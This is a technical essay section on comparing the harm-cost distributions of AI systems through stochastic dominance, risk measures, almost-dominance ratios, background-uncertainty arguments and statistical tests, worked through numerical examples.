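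The order also requires a cost scale with meaningful units. Taking square roots of the costs turns (4, 5) into about (2, 2.24) and (0, 10) into (0, 3.16). The first pair now has the higher mean, 2.12 against 1.58, so the earlier ranking no longer holds. Scores from a cost model trained on comparisons don't have meaningful units.

An evaluator who finds convexity slightly too strong can weaken it. *Dynamic stochastic multi-attribute group decision-making based on fractional-order stochastic dominance criteria* (Wang, Zou and Xie, 2026) uses a family of orders that Müller and co-authors placed between first- and second-order dominance. For costs, the slope of the loss function may fall as the cost rises, but never below γ times its value at any lower cost. Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary dominance, and setting it to 1 gives the increasing convex order. The test is that, above every threshold,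 the area between the exceedance curves where X's curve is higher must be at most γ times the area where it is lower.

For (4, 5) against (0, 10), the first system's curve is higher by 0.5 between costs 0 and 4, an area of 2, and lower by 0.5 between 5 and 10, an area of 2.5. The ratio of these areas is 0.8, so the first system ranks better for any γ of at least 0.8, which allows loss functions whose slope falls by up to a fifth as cost rises. For B against R, nothing above cost 10 offsets B's extra disasters, so no γ ranks B ahead of R.

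### One risk measure or a set of severity weights

Summarizing each system's cost distribution with a single number ranks every pair, apart from ties. But choosing which number to use requires a judgment that dominance does not.

By CVaR, B looks safer than R over the worst 10% of responses (4.85 for B and 5.7 for R), but R looks safer over the worst 1% (42 for B and 30 for R). The ranking switches at about the worst 2.8%. At the worst 0.5% or less, the two systems tie at 50, because every response in that range has the worst outcome on the scale.

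The 10% figures are also less informative than they look. Only 100 of R's responses per 1,000 do any harm, and only 30 of B's, so the worst 10% contains all the harm from either system, and CVaR at that level is just ten times the mean. A tail measure needs a level well below the share of responses that are harmful, and this share keeps falling as systems improve.

A worse problem with CVaR is that it ignores costs outside the tail. A system that does serious harm, at cost 10, in every response has a CVaR of 10 over the worst 1%. CVaR therefore ranks it ahead of A, at 22, and R, at 30, even though R is harmless nine times in ten. An equally weighted average of CVaR and the mean still ranks it ahead of A, at 10 against about 11.2. Limiting the mean as well as CVaR would exclude it.

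Restricting the choice to measures that respect second-order dominance also doesn't settle whether B or R is better. Nitsure and colleagues list several such measures. The cost version of one adds to the mean the average amount by which the cost exceeds the mean. It is 0.96 for B and 1.08 for R, so it ranks B as better. CVaR over the worst 1% ranks R as better. Both measures are defensible, so someone who picks between them after seeing the results can get either ranking.

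Explicit severity weights also rank every pair, but I think they state the judgment in a form others can argue with. A doctor or a regulator can dispute the claim that the worst outcome is as bad as 50 minor lapses, but mostly can't dispute the choice of CVaR at 0.99. The weights also need less precision than one might expect. B has the lower expected loss whenever the worst outcome weighs less than about 78, so evaluators who set that weight at 20, 40 and 70 all rank B higher.

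### Almost stochastic dominance

Agreement within a range of weights is the idea behind *almost stochastic dominance*, which Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002. It accepts a violation, meaning a part of the quantile range where the supposedly safer system has the higher cost, if the violation is small relative to the savings elsewhere. For a candidate X and a reference Y, let

D⁺ = ∫₀¹ (Q_X(q) − Q_Y(q))₊ dq and D⁻ = ∫₀¹ (Q_Y(q) − Q_X(q))₊ dq.

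D⁺ is the area of the violation and D⁻ is the area of the savings. The *violation ratio* by area is D⁺/(D⁺ + D⁻). It is 0 if X is stochastically smaller than Y and 1 if X is larger. For B against R, three groups of ranks matter, and the costs are equal everywhere else:

| Rank in the sorted list | Cost under R | Cost under B | Total gap | Total squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 901–970 | 1 | 0 | 70 saved | 70 |
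| 971–985 | 10 | 1 | 135 saved | 1,215 |
| 993–995 | 10 | 50 | 120 added | 4,800 |

The ratio by area is 120/325, or 0.37.

A bound on this ratio is equivalent to a condition on expected losses. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, prove a general version of the result that D⁺ ≤ γD⁻ if and only if X has no higher expected loss than Y under every loss function whose slope stays between γ and 1. For a single cost, X's expected loss minus Y's is the integral, over all thresholds, of the slope times the difference between their exceedance curves. The least favourable loss function for X has slope 1 where X's curve is higher and slope γ where it is lower, which makes the difference D⁺ − γD⁻.

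For B against R, the smallest γ that works is 120/205, or about 0.59. B therefore has the lower expected loss as long as the steepest part of the loss function is at most 1.7 times as steep as the shallowest. This matches the break-even weight, because multiplying the step from 10 to 50 by 1.7 puts the worst outcome at 78. System C adds 40 units of cost per million responses and saves 319,990, so it has a lower expected loss than R unless some part of the loss function is about 8,000 times as steep as another.

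A cutoff on the ratio can be chosen on the same basis. A cutoff of ε allows the steepest slope to be up to (1 − ε)/ε times the shallowest, which is 19 times for ε = 0.05. On the four-grade scale, a cutoff of 0.05 lets a developer add one worst outcome in exchange for 932 fewer minor lapses. Anyone who finds this trade unacceptable needs a lower cutoff.

At a cutoff of 0.5 the allowed factor is 1, and only straight-line loss functions remain. The arithmetic confirms it. Since the mean is the integral of the quantile function,

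D⁻ − D⁺ = E[Y] − E[X],

so the ratio is at most 0.5 exactly when X's mean is no higher than Y's. Almost dominance by area at 0.5 is the comparison of means under another name.

### The squared version and its cycles

Machine-learning researchers have mostly used a different ratio. In *An optimal transportation approach for assessing almost stochastic order*, del Barrio, Cuesta-Albertos and Matrán (2017) square the gaps between the quantile functions before adding them up. They chose this form partly because they could work out how it behaves in large samples, which they say was not available for Leshno and Levy's ratio. For B against R, the squared ratio is 4,800/6,085, or 0.79. At a cutoff of 0.5, the area version ranks B first and the squared version ranks R first, because squaring gives three gaps of 40 far more weight than 70 gaps of 1.

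Dror and colleagues applied the squared version to neural networks. With a cutoff of 0.5, they found a winner in all 510 of their comparisons, whereas requiring both a higher mean and a lower standard deviation decided only 49% of them. The ratios for the two directions always add up to 1, so, sampling error aside, one of them must be below 0.5 unless they tie. This makes the perfect score weaker evidence than it seems. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, a software package for such tests, recommend a cutoff of 0.2, which balanced false alarms against missed differences in their simulations. That is a sensible basis for deciding whether a new training method works, but it is unrelated to how many extra disasters are tolerable.

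The squared version also has a logical defect: it can rank systems in a circle. Take three systems with three equally likely costs each.

| System | Costs | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 13, 18 | 11.33 |
| Q | 0, 15, 20 | 11.67 |
| S | 2, 12, 22 | 12.00 |

- Q against P: one cost is lower by 3 and two are higher by 2. The ratio is 8/17, or 0.47, so Q beats P.
- S against Q: again one cost is lower by 3 and two are higher by 2, so S beats Q.
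- P against S: one cost is lower by 4 and two are higher by 1. The ratio is 2/18, or 0.11, so P beats S.

A developer who follows these verdicts can end up worse off than at the start. Adding 1 to each of P's costs gives a system with costs (4, 14, 19). Compared with S, this system has one cost lower by 3 and two higher by 2, so it also beats S at 0.47. After three approved replacements, the developer has a system that costs 1 more than P at every quantile, which is the same kind of drift that the permissive rule allows.

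Lowering the cutoff makes the circles longer but doesn't remove them. For example, suppose a developer starts with a system that has ten equally likely costs, spaced 100 apart, and each new system lowers a different cost by 9 and raises the other nine by 1. The squared ratio is 9/90, so every step passes at a cutoff of 0.1. After ten steps, each cost has fallen once by 9 and risen nine times by 1, so the developer is back at the first system.

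The area version can't do this. The violation from X to Z is at most the violation from X to Y plus the one from Y to Z, because a cost that rises over two steps must rise by at least that much within them. Substituting D⁻ = D⁺ + E[Y] − E[X] into D⁺ ≤ γD⁻ gives

(1 − γ)D⁺ ≤ γ(E[Y] − E[X]).

Differences in means add up exactly from step to step, so if the condition holds for both steps, it holds for the whole. Squared gaps don't add up this way. Müller and Wiesel conclude that squared ratios can usefully measure distance from dominance but don't by themselves provide an order suitable for decisions. That seems a decisive reason to prefer the area version for a safety rule.

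### Dependence on the cost scale

Adding a constant to all costs or multiplying them by a positive number changes neither ratio. Stretching one part of the scale changes both, as B and R show when the worst outcome gets a different cost:

| Cost of the worst outcome | Ratio by area | Ratio by squared gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, B passes the area version of almost dominance up to the break-even weight, but passes the squared version only up to a weight of about 31. The evaluator therefore still has to decide how bad the worst outcome is, although almost dominance allows some error in that judgment.

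Light (2026), in *Tractable Relaxations of Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and CVaR*, offers a way to state that tolerance directly. The evaluator sets lower and upper limits on the weight each threshold may receive, and one system counts as safer if it does at least as well under every weighting within those limits. Compared with R, B has 70 fewer responses per 1,000 above cost 0, 15 fewer above 1, and 3 more above 10. If the only limit is a cap on the top threshold's share of the total weight, the least favourable weighting for B puts the full cap on that threshold and the rest on threshold 1, where B's saving is smaller. B then passes if the cap is at most 15/18, or 83%. On the original scale, the step from 10 to 50 makes up 80% of the range, so B passes narrowly with the cap set at that share.

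Light also recommends reporting the smallest tolerance at which one distribution dominates the other, which avoids choosing a cutoff. Light compared two groups of sellers on a Brazilian online marketplace, picked so that one had a much better delivery record. That group had the better average on every later measure of service, but exact dominance failed because of a small part of the distribution of one measure, the time parcels spent with the carrier. The smallest tolerance showed how minor the failure was. Müller and Wiesel give a similar example with hourly sunshine in Rome and in Siegen, a German town. Rome doesn't dominate Siegen in any year from 2004 to 2024, but the smallest γ is always between 0.11 and 0.16.

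(Both examples compare several quantities at once, which gives dominance more ways to fail than a single cost does.)

### Relative dominance over a set of models

A single cutoff for all pairs is awkward when there are many models to rank, and Nitsure and colleagues proposed a method without one in 2024. For each model, they average its squared violation ratios against all the other models, and the model with the lowest average ranks first. They call this relative first-order dominance. A second-order version applies the same steps to running totals of the quantile function.

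The averages always produce a complete ranking. They also agree with exact dominance, because a system with lower costs at every rank has a lower ratio against every rival. Among A, B and R, the averages are about 0.002 for A, 0.61 for R and 0.89 for B. This places R ahead of B, the reverse of their order by mean.

Their main experiment covered 12 language models and 5,000 instructions. They used eight automatic metrics to score how well each response matched the expected one. To combine the metrics, they converted each score to its percentile among all the models' scores and took a geometric mean. They then compared the dominance rankings with the mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic that measures how often a model beats the others but not by how much.

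Flan-T5, an older Google model, came sixth by mean win rate but eleventh by relative first-order dominance and twelfth by the second-order version. No other model moved by more than three places. Rankings based on ChatGPT's judgments of the responses also put Flan-T5 in the bottom two, which suggests that it had real failures that the win rate didn't reflect. But the metrics measured quality rather than harm, and one outlier among 12 models doesn't show how often a leaderboard would be misleading in this way.

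In their second experiment, on toxic language, Llama 2 70B judged on its completions alone ranked as less toxic than Falcon 40B on both toxic and non-toxic prompts, but as more toxic on the two sets combined. Relative dominance can reverse like this when categories are pooled, although exact dominance on a fixed cost score can't. The percentiles in the combined score also depend on which responses are in the pool.

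The rankings also depend on which other models are in the set. With only two models, the method reduces to the squared version at a cutoff of 0.5, as Nitsure and colleagues note, so Q ranks ahead of P. If S is added, the averages become 0.32 for P, 0.50 for Q and 0.68 for S, and P moves ahead of Q although neither has changed. A developer could therefore improve a model's rank by choosing which rivals to include. This matters little for a survey of the field, but it makes the method unsuitable as a rule for accepting a single new system.

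### Choosing a method

The methods give different verdicts on the same four pairs. Here V is the version with costs distributed as N(0, 2):

| Method | (4, 5) against (0, 10) | B against R | C against R | V against U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing convex order | safer | unranked | unranked | unranked |
| CVaR over the worst 1% | safer | less safe | safer | less safe |
| Area ratio, cutoff 0.05 | unranked | unranked | safer | safer |
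| Area ratio, cutoff 0.5 (the mean) | safer | safer | safer | safer |
| Squared ratio, cutoff 0.5 | safer | less safe | safer | safer |

Since B can pass or fail depending on the row, the evaluator has to fix the method before seeing the results. Which one to fix depends mostly on what is known about the costs:

- **The costs have an order but no reliable units**, as with scores learned from comparisons. None of these methods is justified. The pair stays unranked until someone assigns severities, and the default in the acceptance rule applies.
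- **The costs have natural units, such as money or injuries, and large losses are at least proportionally bad.** The increasing convex order comes first, because it asks for nothing more. It will often leave the pair open.
- **The crossing looks trivial.** The area ratio suits this case, with a cutoff derived from the largest believable difference in slope. The smallest γ belongs in the report whether or not the system passes.
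- **People can agree on severity weights, or at least on a range.** Expected loss then decides, and the break-even weight shows how close the decision was.
- **A regulator or an insurer cares about a particular part of the tail.** CVaR at a level fixed in advance does the job, provided that a separate limit applies to the mean.
- **The aim is to survey many models rather than to approve one.** Relative dominance gives a quick overall ranking that is more sensitive to bad failures than a win rate.

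## Whether unrelated uncertainty can settle the comparison

Every method that ranks B against R needs some assumption about how bad the outcomes are. One objection to this setup, from decision theory, is that dominance compares the options in isolation, while the people choosing often care about a larger total, such as all the harm in the world, which also depends on many unrelated things. Adding the same unrelated uncertainty to both options can make one dominate the other.

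### The independent-noise theorem

Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, prove the general result. For costs, it is:

If X and Y have finite means and E[X] < E[Y], then there is a random variable Z, independent of both, such that X + Z is stochastically smaller than Y + Z.

The theorem assumes nothing else about X and Y, so it applies to B, whose mean cost is 0.485, and R, whose mean cost is 0.570. The converse also holds for any noise Z with a finite mean, so such noise can never put the option with the higher mean cost ahead. Adding more independent noise doesn't undo the order, so a single noise term can rank a whole list of options, such as A ahead of B and B ahead of R.

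The proof starts from the area between the exceedance curves. If Z has density f, then

P(R + Z > s) − P(B + Z > s) = ∫ (P(R > t) − P(B > t)) f(s − t) dt.

The difference in brackets is 0.070 for t between 0 and 1, 0.015 between 1 and 10, and −0.003 between 10 and 50. The areas are 0.070, 0.135 and −0.120, which add up to 0.085, the difference between the means. If f is almost flat over a stretch of length 50, it gives all three areas almost the same weight, so the integral is positive.

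Keeping the integral positive for every s is difficult because every density has to fall towards zero eventually. Pomatto and colleagues solve this by adding a random number of extra terms to a normal variable with a large spread. That number is usually zero, so Z is almost indistinguishable from normal noise except in its tails.

For B and R, a simpler choice of Z is Laplace noise, whose density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, in proportion to e^{−|z|/ρ}, where ρ is the scale. B + Z is stochastically smaller than R + Z when ρ is above about 51. At that scale, the noise has a standard deviation of about 72, which is more than the cost of the worst outcome. For system C, which adds one worst outcome per million responses, a scale of only about 4 is enough to make C + Z stochastically smaller than R + Z.

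The noise can be much larger than the stakes. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, Pomatto and colleagues construct noise with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes taking the bet dominate refusing it. They consider noise of this size plausible for someone who faces possible unemployment or changes in house prices.

### The exponential-moment test

Normal noise can't rank B ahead of R, however large its spread. To see why, take the loss function e^{λc} with λ > 0. If B + Z were stochastically smaller than R + Z, its expected loss would be no higher. Because Z is independent, that expected loss is a product:

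E[e^{λ(B + Z)}] = E[e^{λB}] × E[e^{λZ}].

The same holds for R. If E[e^{λZ}] is finite, it cancels, and what remains is the requirement E[e^{λB}] ≤ E[e^{λR}]. B and R have the same maximum cost, 50, but B reaches it more often. A steep enough exponential therefore gives B the higher average:

| λ | E[e^{λR}] | E[e^{λB}] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0066 | 1.0061 |
| 0.05 | 1.076 | 1.095 |
| 0.10 | 1.79 | 2.19 |

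The order of the two costs' exponential moments switches at λ ≈ 0.0195. Adding independent noise Z can make B stochastically smaller only if E[e^{λZ}] is infinite for every λ above that value. Roughly, the probability in the noise's upper tail must halve no faster than once every 35 units of cost. Normal noise cannot do this because all its exponential moments are finite.

Bounded noise can't settle the comparison either, for the same reason. This can also be shown directly. If Z can't exceed m, the total can exceed m + 10 only when the response itself costs 50, which happens more often under B.

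This failure can be too small to matter in practice. With normal noise of standard deviation 1,000, the exceedance curves cross about 19.5 standard deviations above zero. Neither total would reach that level even once in 10⁸⁰ trials. As with the normal distributions U and V, exact dominance fails because of outcomes that no one will observe.

Exponential moments also explain why heavy-tailed noise favours the mean over other summaries. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, characterize the summary numbers that respect dominance and add up across independent quantities. For bounded quantities, each is a weighted average of measures of the form

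K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[e^{aX}],

with the mean, minimum and maximum as limiting cases. At a = 0.05, K_a is 1.46 for R and 1.81 for B, so it ranks R as safer. But for any a other than 0, K_a is infinite for some heavy-tailed quantities with finite moments. If the summary has to be finite for all quantities with finite moments, only the mean remains.

### Tarsney's theory of rational choice

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, discovered the effect independently and used it to defend dominance as a complete theory of rational choice. On this theory, an option is permissible if and only if no other option dominates it. (Tarsney works with payoffs, where more is better.) The theory looks far too permissive because, for example, it doesn't require someone to choose a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 51% chance of saving 10.

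Tarsney argues that people who care about the total value in the world are also uncertain about everything else that contributes to it, and calls this *background uncertainty*. Suppose an action saves two lives or causes one death with equal probability, and the alternative is to do nothing. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates. But acting dominates if the probability density of the background value never changes by more than a factor of 2 over an interval of length 3.

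More generally, the test uses the area between the options' exceedance curves where the first option does better, divided by the area where it does worse. The first option dominates if this ratio is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes over the range of the options' payoffs. For B against R, the ratio is 0.205/0.120, or about 1.7. The same ratio limited how unequal the slopes of the loss function could be in almost stochastic dominance.

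Tarsney calculates how closely the theory follows expected value when the background has a Laplace distribution and a 95% chance of lying within 500 lives of zero. In both cases below, the action also has a 50% chance of causing one death.

| Possible benefit | Probability needed for a higher expected value | Probability needed for dominance over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 lives saved | 0.25 | 0.2523 |
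| 2,000 lives saved | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

With ordinary stakes, an agent whose only rule is dominance has to choose almost exactly as an expected-value maximizer would. The agent has more freedom when the case for acting depends on a small chance of a huge benefit. Tarsney counts this as an advantage, because maximizing expected value can require people to sacrifice a large, likely benefit for a tiny chance of an astronomical one.

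The same freedom applies to catastrophes, which makes the theory less attractive as a safety rule. Tarsney estimates that if the background uncertainty spans the value of a billion lives, an option offering a benefit with a probability below about one in a billion can't dominate saving one life for certain, however large the benefit is. By symmetry, the theory would permit an option whose chance of killing any number of people is below that threshold if the alternative would certainly kill one person.

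The argument also works only if the background has heavy tails. Tarsney expects them mainly because no one knows an upper limit on the size of the universe or on the number of beings with welfare in it. A further reason is that anyone unsure which distribution is right should average over the candidates. Far enough out, the heaviest tail among them dominates the average, so even a little confidence in one heavy-tailed distribution is enough to give the average a heavy tail.

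### Objections and replies

The conclusion seems strange because it makes a decision here depend on uncertainty about distant galaxies. Tarsney replies with a story about Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. Either choice seems reasonable. Now suppose a box will later add a random number of happy or unhappy years, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution with a scale of 10,000 years. The safe option no longer guarantees at least 100 years, and the gamble now gives a better chance of reaching 100 years or any other total.

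The reply works well for Methuselah, who cares only about one sum. Tarsney extends it to any moral view on which the reasons for an action add up to a single measure of how worthwhile it is. But many people think benefits to others don't offset a grave harm to one person. If they are right, the harm can't simply be added to a background total, and the theorem doesn't apply.

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it "absurd" to leave options unranked whenever neither dominates the other. Background uncertainty reduces the number of such cases, but the long shots remain unranked. A more modest version of Tarsney's view avoids the objection. It keeps ordinary expected-utility theory, which already respects dominance, and accepts that under heavy-tailed background uncertainty, very different attitudes to risk produce nearly the same rankings.

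Lotteries with infinite means cause more trouble. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2016) consider two, arranged so that each pays its minimum exactly when the other doesn't. A third, slightly better lottery dominates each of them, but their average dominates the third. It seems implausible that an average could be better than both of the lotteries averaged. Tarsney replies that this intuition comes from finite cases. Here, averaging produces the distribution of the original lottery with 1 added to every prize, which is plainly an improvement.

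Tarsney's argument helps less if the universe contains infinite value, since extending it would require an agreed way to compare infinite worlds. But expected value theory does no better. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence plausibly supports a distribution so heavy-tailed that the expected value of humanity's future is undefined. Expected value theory alone would then never rank one real option above another. Stochastic dominance could still rank some options, because it doesn't require the background uncertainty to have a mean.

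### Units and independence in a safety comparison

For B and R, the noise has to be added to the cost, so costs need meaningful units, which scores learned from comparisons lack. An evaluator who puts the worst outcome at 50 and one who puts it at 100 will still disagree after adding noise, because at 100 sufficiently heavy-tailed noise makes R stochastically smaller than B. The theorem can resolve disagreements only between people who accept the same costs but have different attitudes to risk in the total.

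The noise must also be independent of the choice of system and the cost that system produces. Harm from unrelated road accidents probably meets this condition, but much of the uncertainty about a deployment doesn't. For example, an uncertain number of users multiplies the cost instead of adding to it, and a new type of attack may make the system fail on the same days as many other systems.

Whether to include unrelated uncertainty also depends on whose total matters. A regulator who has to limit the harm from one system has no reason to add harm from elsewhere before comparing it with a reference. A developer who cares about the overall total, and whose background uncertainty is large enough, can compare mean costs directly without adding the noise. The theorem gives the developer a reason to do this, but the result is still a ranking by mean cost.

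### Adding up many independent uses

A deployed system gives many responses and their costs add up, so repetition might seem to supply the missing noise. Over a million responses, B's total averages 485,000 and R's averages 570,000. If the costs are independent, the difference between the totals averages about 14 times its standard deviation, so B's total is almost certain to be lower.

But B's total is never stochastically smaller than R's, however many responses there are. The highest possible total for n responses is 50n, which B reaches with probability 0.008ⁿ and R with probability 0.005ⁿ. For ten responses, B is 110 times as likely as R to reach it. The comparison still moves towards the ranking by means as responses are added, because the cumulative distributions cross at totals that are increasingly unlikely. For a million responses, they cross at about 1.08 million, nearly twice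 R's average, and the probability that either system reaches that total is below 1 in 10^{2,000}.

Aubrun and Nechita (2007), in *Stochastic domination for iterated convolutions and catalytic majorization*, give conditions under which long sums do become ordered. For bounded costs, the total for X is stochastically smaller than the total for Y from some number of uses onward if:

- E[e^{λX}] < E[e^{λY}] for every λ > 0, and the reverse inequality holds for every λ < 0;
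- X has a lower mean, a lower minimum and a lower maximum than Y.

The same conditions, with ties allowed, must hold for the totals to be ordered in X's favour after any number of uses. B fails against R for every λ above about 0.0195. The condition on the minimum can also rule out an ordering. A system that costs 4 or 5 with equal probability has a lower mean than one that costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, but after n uses its total is at least 4n, while the other's can be 0.

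Dominance can also appear and disappear as the number of uses grows, before it holds permanently. In an example from Aubrun and Nechita, X costs 0 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6, and Y costs 1 with probability 0.8 and 3 with probability 0.2. X's total is stochastically smaller for every even number of uses, but for odd numbers only from nine onward. Aubrun and Nechita also show that the number of uses needed can be arbitrarily large, so an evaluator can't check a few short runs and assume that longer ones will give the same result.

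Over many responses, B will also almost certainly produce about 3,000 extra worst outcomes per million, so repetition doesn't settle how to weigh them against the reduction in lesser harms. If failures share a cause, the costs aren't independent, and their total can stay far from its average even over a very long run.

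## Establishing dominance from a sample of outcomes

The running example gives exact probabilities, but in practice an evaluator has only a sample of responses. Sample curves can cross even when the true curves don't, and this almost always happens with two samples of continuous costs from the same system. Sample curves can also fail to cross when the true curves do. A statistical test has to allow for both errors, and the evaluator first has to decide which claim to use as the null hypothesis.

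### Two null hypotheses

A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, a claim that it rejects only if the data would be unlikely were the claim true. For dominance there are two candidates:

- The *null of dominance*: the new system's cost is stochastically smaller than the reference's, or equal to it.
- The *null of non-dominance*: at one or more thresholds, the new system is at least as likely as the reference to exceed the threshold.

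Davidson and Duclos (2008), in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance*, note that most earlier tests took dominance as the null hypothesis, largely from convention and convenience. Rejecting that null shows that the new system is more harmful at some threshold. Failing to reject it shows very little, because tests on small samples rarely reject any null hypothesis.

System B produces the worst outcome at a rate of 8 per 1,000 responses, compared with 5 per 1,000 for R. If an evaluator draws 1,000 responses from each system and runs a one-sided 5% test on that difference, the test detects B's higher rate only about one time in five. With 100 responses from each, it does so about one time in twelve. A rule that accepts a system whenever the test fails to reject the null hypothesis of dominance therefore rewards developers for testing less.

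For a safety case, the evaluator needs to reject the null of non-dominance, because that leaves dominance as the only possibility. This is harder than rejecting the null of dominance. Davidson and Duclos illustrate it with a three-grade scale, which has two thresholds and so two differences between the systems. Both differences must significantly favour the new system to reject non-dominance. If one clearly favours it and the other is close to zero, the evaluator can reject neither dominance nor non-dominance, and has to collect more data or leave the question open.

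### Passing at every threshold

Let p̂_R and p̂_A be the shares of sampled responses above a threshold t, and n_R and n_A the sample sizes. If the samples are independent, the usual test statistic at t is

z(t) = (p̂_R − p̂_A) / √(p̂_R(1 − p̂_R)/n_R + p̂_A(1 − p̂_A)/n_A).

In 1994, Kaur, Prakasa Rao and Singh proposed using the smallest z(t) over all thresholds as the test statistic. Applied to costs, their test at the 5% level declares A stochastically smaller if this minimum is above 1.645. A must therefore pass a separate one-sided test at every threshold.

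Running many tests usually calls for a stricter cutoff in each, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. Here no correction is necessary. If A is not stochastically smaller, there is some threshold at which it is no better than R. A false declaration requires A to pass at that threshold too, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other thresholds there are. (The null of dominance does need a correction, because one false alarm at any threshold is enough to reject it.)

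This reduces the test's power. Davidson and Duclos show that the error rate is highest when the two curves touch at exactly one threshold and A is better everywhere else. If the curves touch at several thresholds, A has to look better by chance at all of them, and the error rate can be far below 5%.

For A against R, the result depends almost entirely on the top threshold. The z values below assume that the sample shares match the true rates. The last column gives the sample size each system needs for an 80% chance of passing at that threshold.

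| Cost above | R per 1,000 | A per 1,000 | z with 1,000 responses each | z with 10,000 each | Responses needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 3.3 | 10.5 | 570 |
| 1 | 30 | 15 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 12,300 |

The last figure comes from the standard formula

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (p_R(1 − p_R) + p_A(1 − p_A)) / (p_R − p_A)²,

where 0.842 is the normal quantile for 80% power. At 12,300 responses each, the evaluator expects about 37 worst outcomes from A and 62 from R. For rare harms, it is this number of events that matters, about 100 in total for a ratio of 3 to 5. If the rates were 3 and 5 per million instead, the same comparison would take more than 12 million responses from each system.

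Testing A against a fixed curve takes fewer responses than testing it against a sample from R, because only A contributes sampling error. Showing that A is below a fixed limit of 5 per 1,000 takes about 6,600 responses from A and none from R.

Running both systems on the same prompts can also reduce the sample needed. Suppose A produces the worst outcome on three prompts per 1,000, and R also produces it on two of those three. Those two pairs cancel out of the comparison, and about 6,200 pairs are enough. The test then has to account for the correlation between the two systems' outcomes. *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance: Some Further Results*, a follow-up paper, covers this case.

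Drawing many responses to each prompt increases the number of responses the evaluator needs. If ten responses to one prompt have a correlation of 0.1 in whether they cause severe harm, each provides only about half as much information as an independent one, and the evaluator needs roughly 23,400 responses instead of 12,300.

The normal approximation behind z(t) is also doubtful when events are few. Davidson and Duclos replace it with a bootstrap, which simulates many new data sets and checks how often they produce a minimum as large as the real one. The simulated data must come from distributions for which dominance just fails, so they use the distributions closest to the data whose curves touch at one threshold. If 10,000 responses from each system contain 30 worst outcomes for A and 50 for R, the top threshold is the natural place for the curves to touch, and the method gives both systems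 the pooled rate of 4 per 1,000 there. In their simulations, the bootstrap was considerably more reliable than the normal approximation. On household income surveys, the two methods sometimes led to different conclusions even with fairly large samples.

### The top of a continuous scale

On a continuous scale, the test of non-dominance can never succeed over the whole range. Suppose A looks better than R at every threshold in the sample. The single highest cost must then come from R. Just below that cost, R has one response above the threshold and A has none, so p̂_R = 1/n_R and p̂_A = 0. Substituting these into the formula gives

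z = 1/√(1 − 1/n_R),

which is about 1 for any reasonable sample size. The minimum can't be higher than this, so it never reaches 1.645, whether the evaluator has a thousand responses or a billion. More data moves the highest observed cost further out, where there is again only one response to go on.

The same thing happens at the lowest observed cost. With harm scores, the problem often doesn't arise at that end, because many responses score exactly zero, but it usually does at the top. A scale with a few grades can avoid it at both ends. The running example has only three thresholds, and enough data will show how the systems compare at each one, as long as they really differ there.

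For continuous costs, Davidson and Duclos recommend claiming only *restricted dominance*, which is dominance at every threshold within a stated range. If A's exceedance curve is below R's from t₁ to t₂, A's expected loss is no higher than R's under any nondecreasing loss function that is flat below t₁ and above t₂. Such a function treats all costs above t₂ as equally bad.

Davidson and Duclos developed the idea partly for poverty research, where one can defend treating all outcomes past a threshold as equally bad. On some views of poverty, everyone below a survival income is in desperate need, and exactly how far below matters little. This argument doesn't carry over well to AI harm. Treating everything above "serious" as equally bad gives the same result as merging the grades 10 and 50, which is the change that made B pass. A claim of restricted dominance should therefore include an upper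 limit on how often costs exceed t₂ and some account of how bad those outcomes could be.

The evaluator can fix the range of thresholds in advance or let the data determine it by starting at the lowest threshold and moving up until A first fails. With 1,000 responses each and sample shares equal to the true rates, A passes at thresholds 0 and 1 but fails at 10. The evaluator can then claim that A causes harm less often than R, and serious harm less often, but not yet that it produces the worst outcomes less often. The 5% error rate still holds, because a false claim requires A to pass at the first threshold where it is no better than R.

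A range found in this way mostly reflects the size of the sample. Davidson and Duclos distinguish it from a range chosen on ethical or regulatory grounds, regardless of sample size. A safety case needs both, to check whether the range the data support covers the range that matters.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests and confidence bands

The best-known test of the null hypothesis of dominance uses the *one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*. For costs, this is the largest amount by which the new system's exceedance curve rises above the reference's. Arnold and colleagues trace the method to McFadden, who in 1989 worked out how the statistic behaves in large samples, assuming among other things that the CDFs are continuous. In 2003, Barrett and Donald extended the method to higher orders of dominance and used resampling to find the cutoff.

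For continuous costs and 10,000 responses per system, the 5% cutoff is about 0.017. B's exceedance curve is above R's by at most 0.003, so the test has almost no chance of detecting this violation. The cutoff falls to 0.003 only at about 333,000 responses per system. Resampling the four-grade data lowers the cutoff to roughly 0.006 at 10,000 responses, still twice the size of B's violation. A test at the top threshold alone needs about 8,900 responses per system for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or 12,700 with a correction for testing three thresholds.

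The statistic performs poorly here because a gap of 0.003 counts the same wherever it occurs. Near the middle of a distribution, chance alone often produces a gap that large. The same gap between rates of 5 and 8 per 1,000 is strong evidence, but the cutoff has to allow for the noisier thresholds near the middle.

A *simultaneous confidence band* for a CDF has the same weakness. This is a strip around the sample curve that contains the whole true curve with a stated probability. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a 95% band extends on either side by

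ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)).

At n = 10,000 that is about 1.4 percentage points. R, A and B all produce the worst outcome in less than 1% of responses, so the band is wider than any of these rates or the differences between them.

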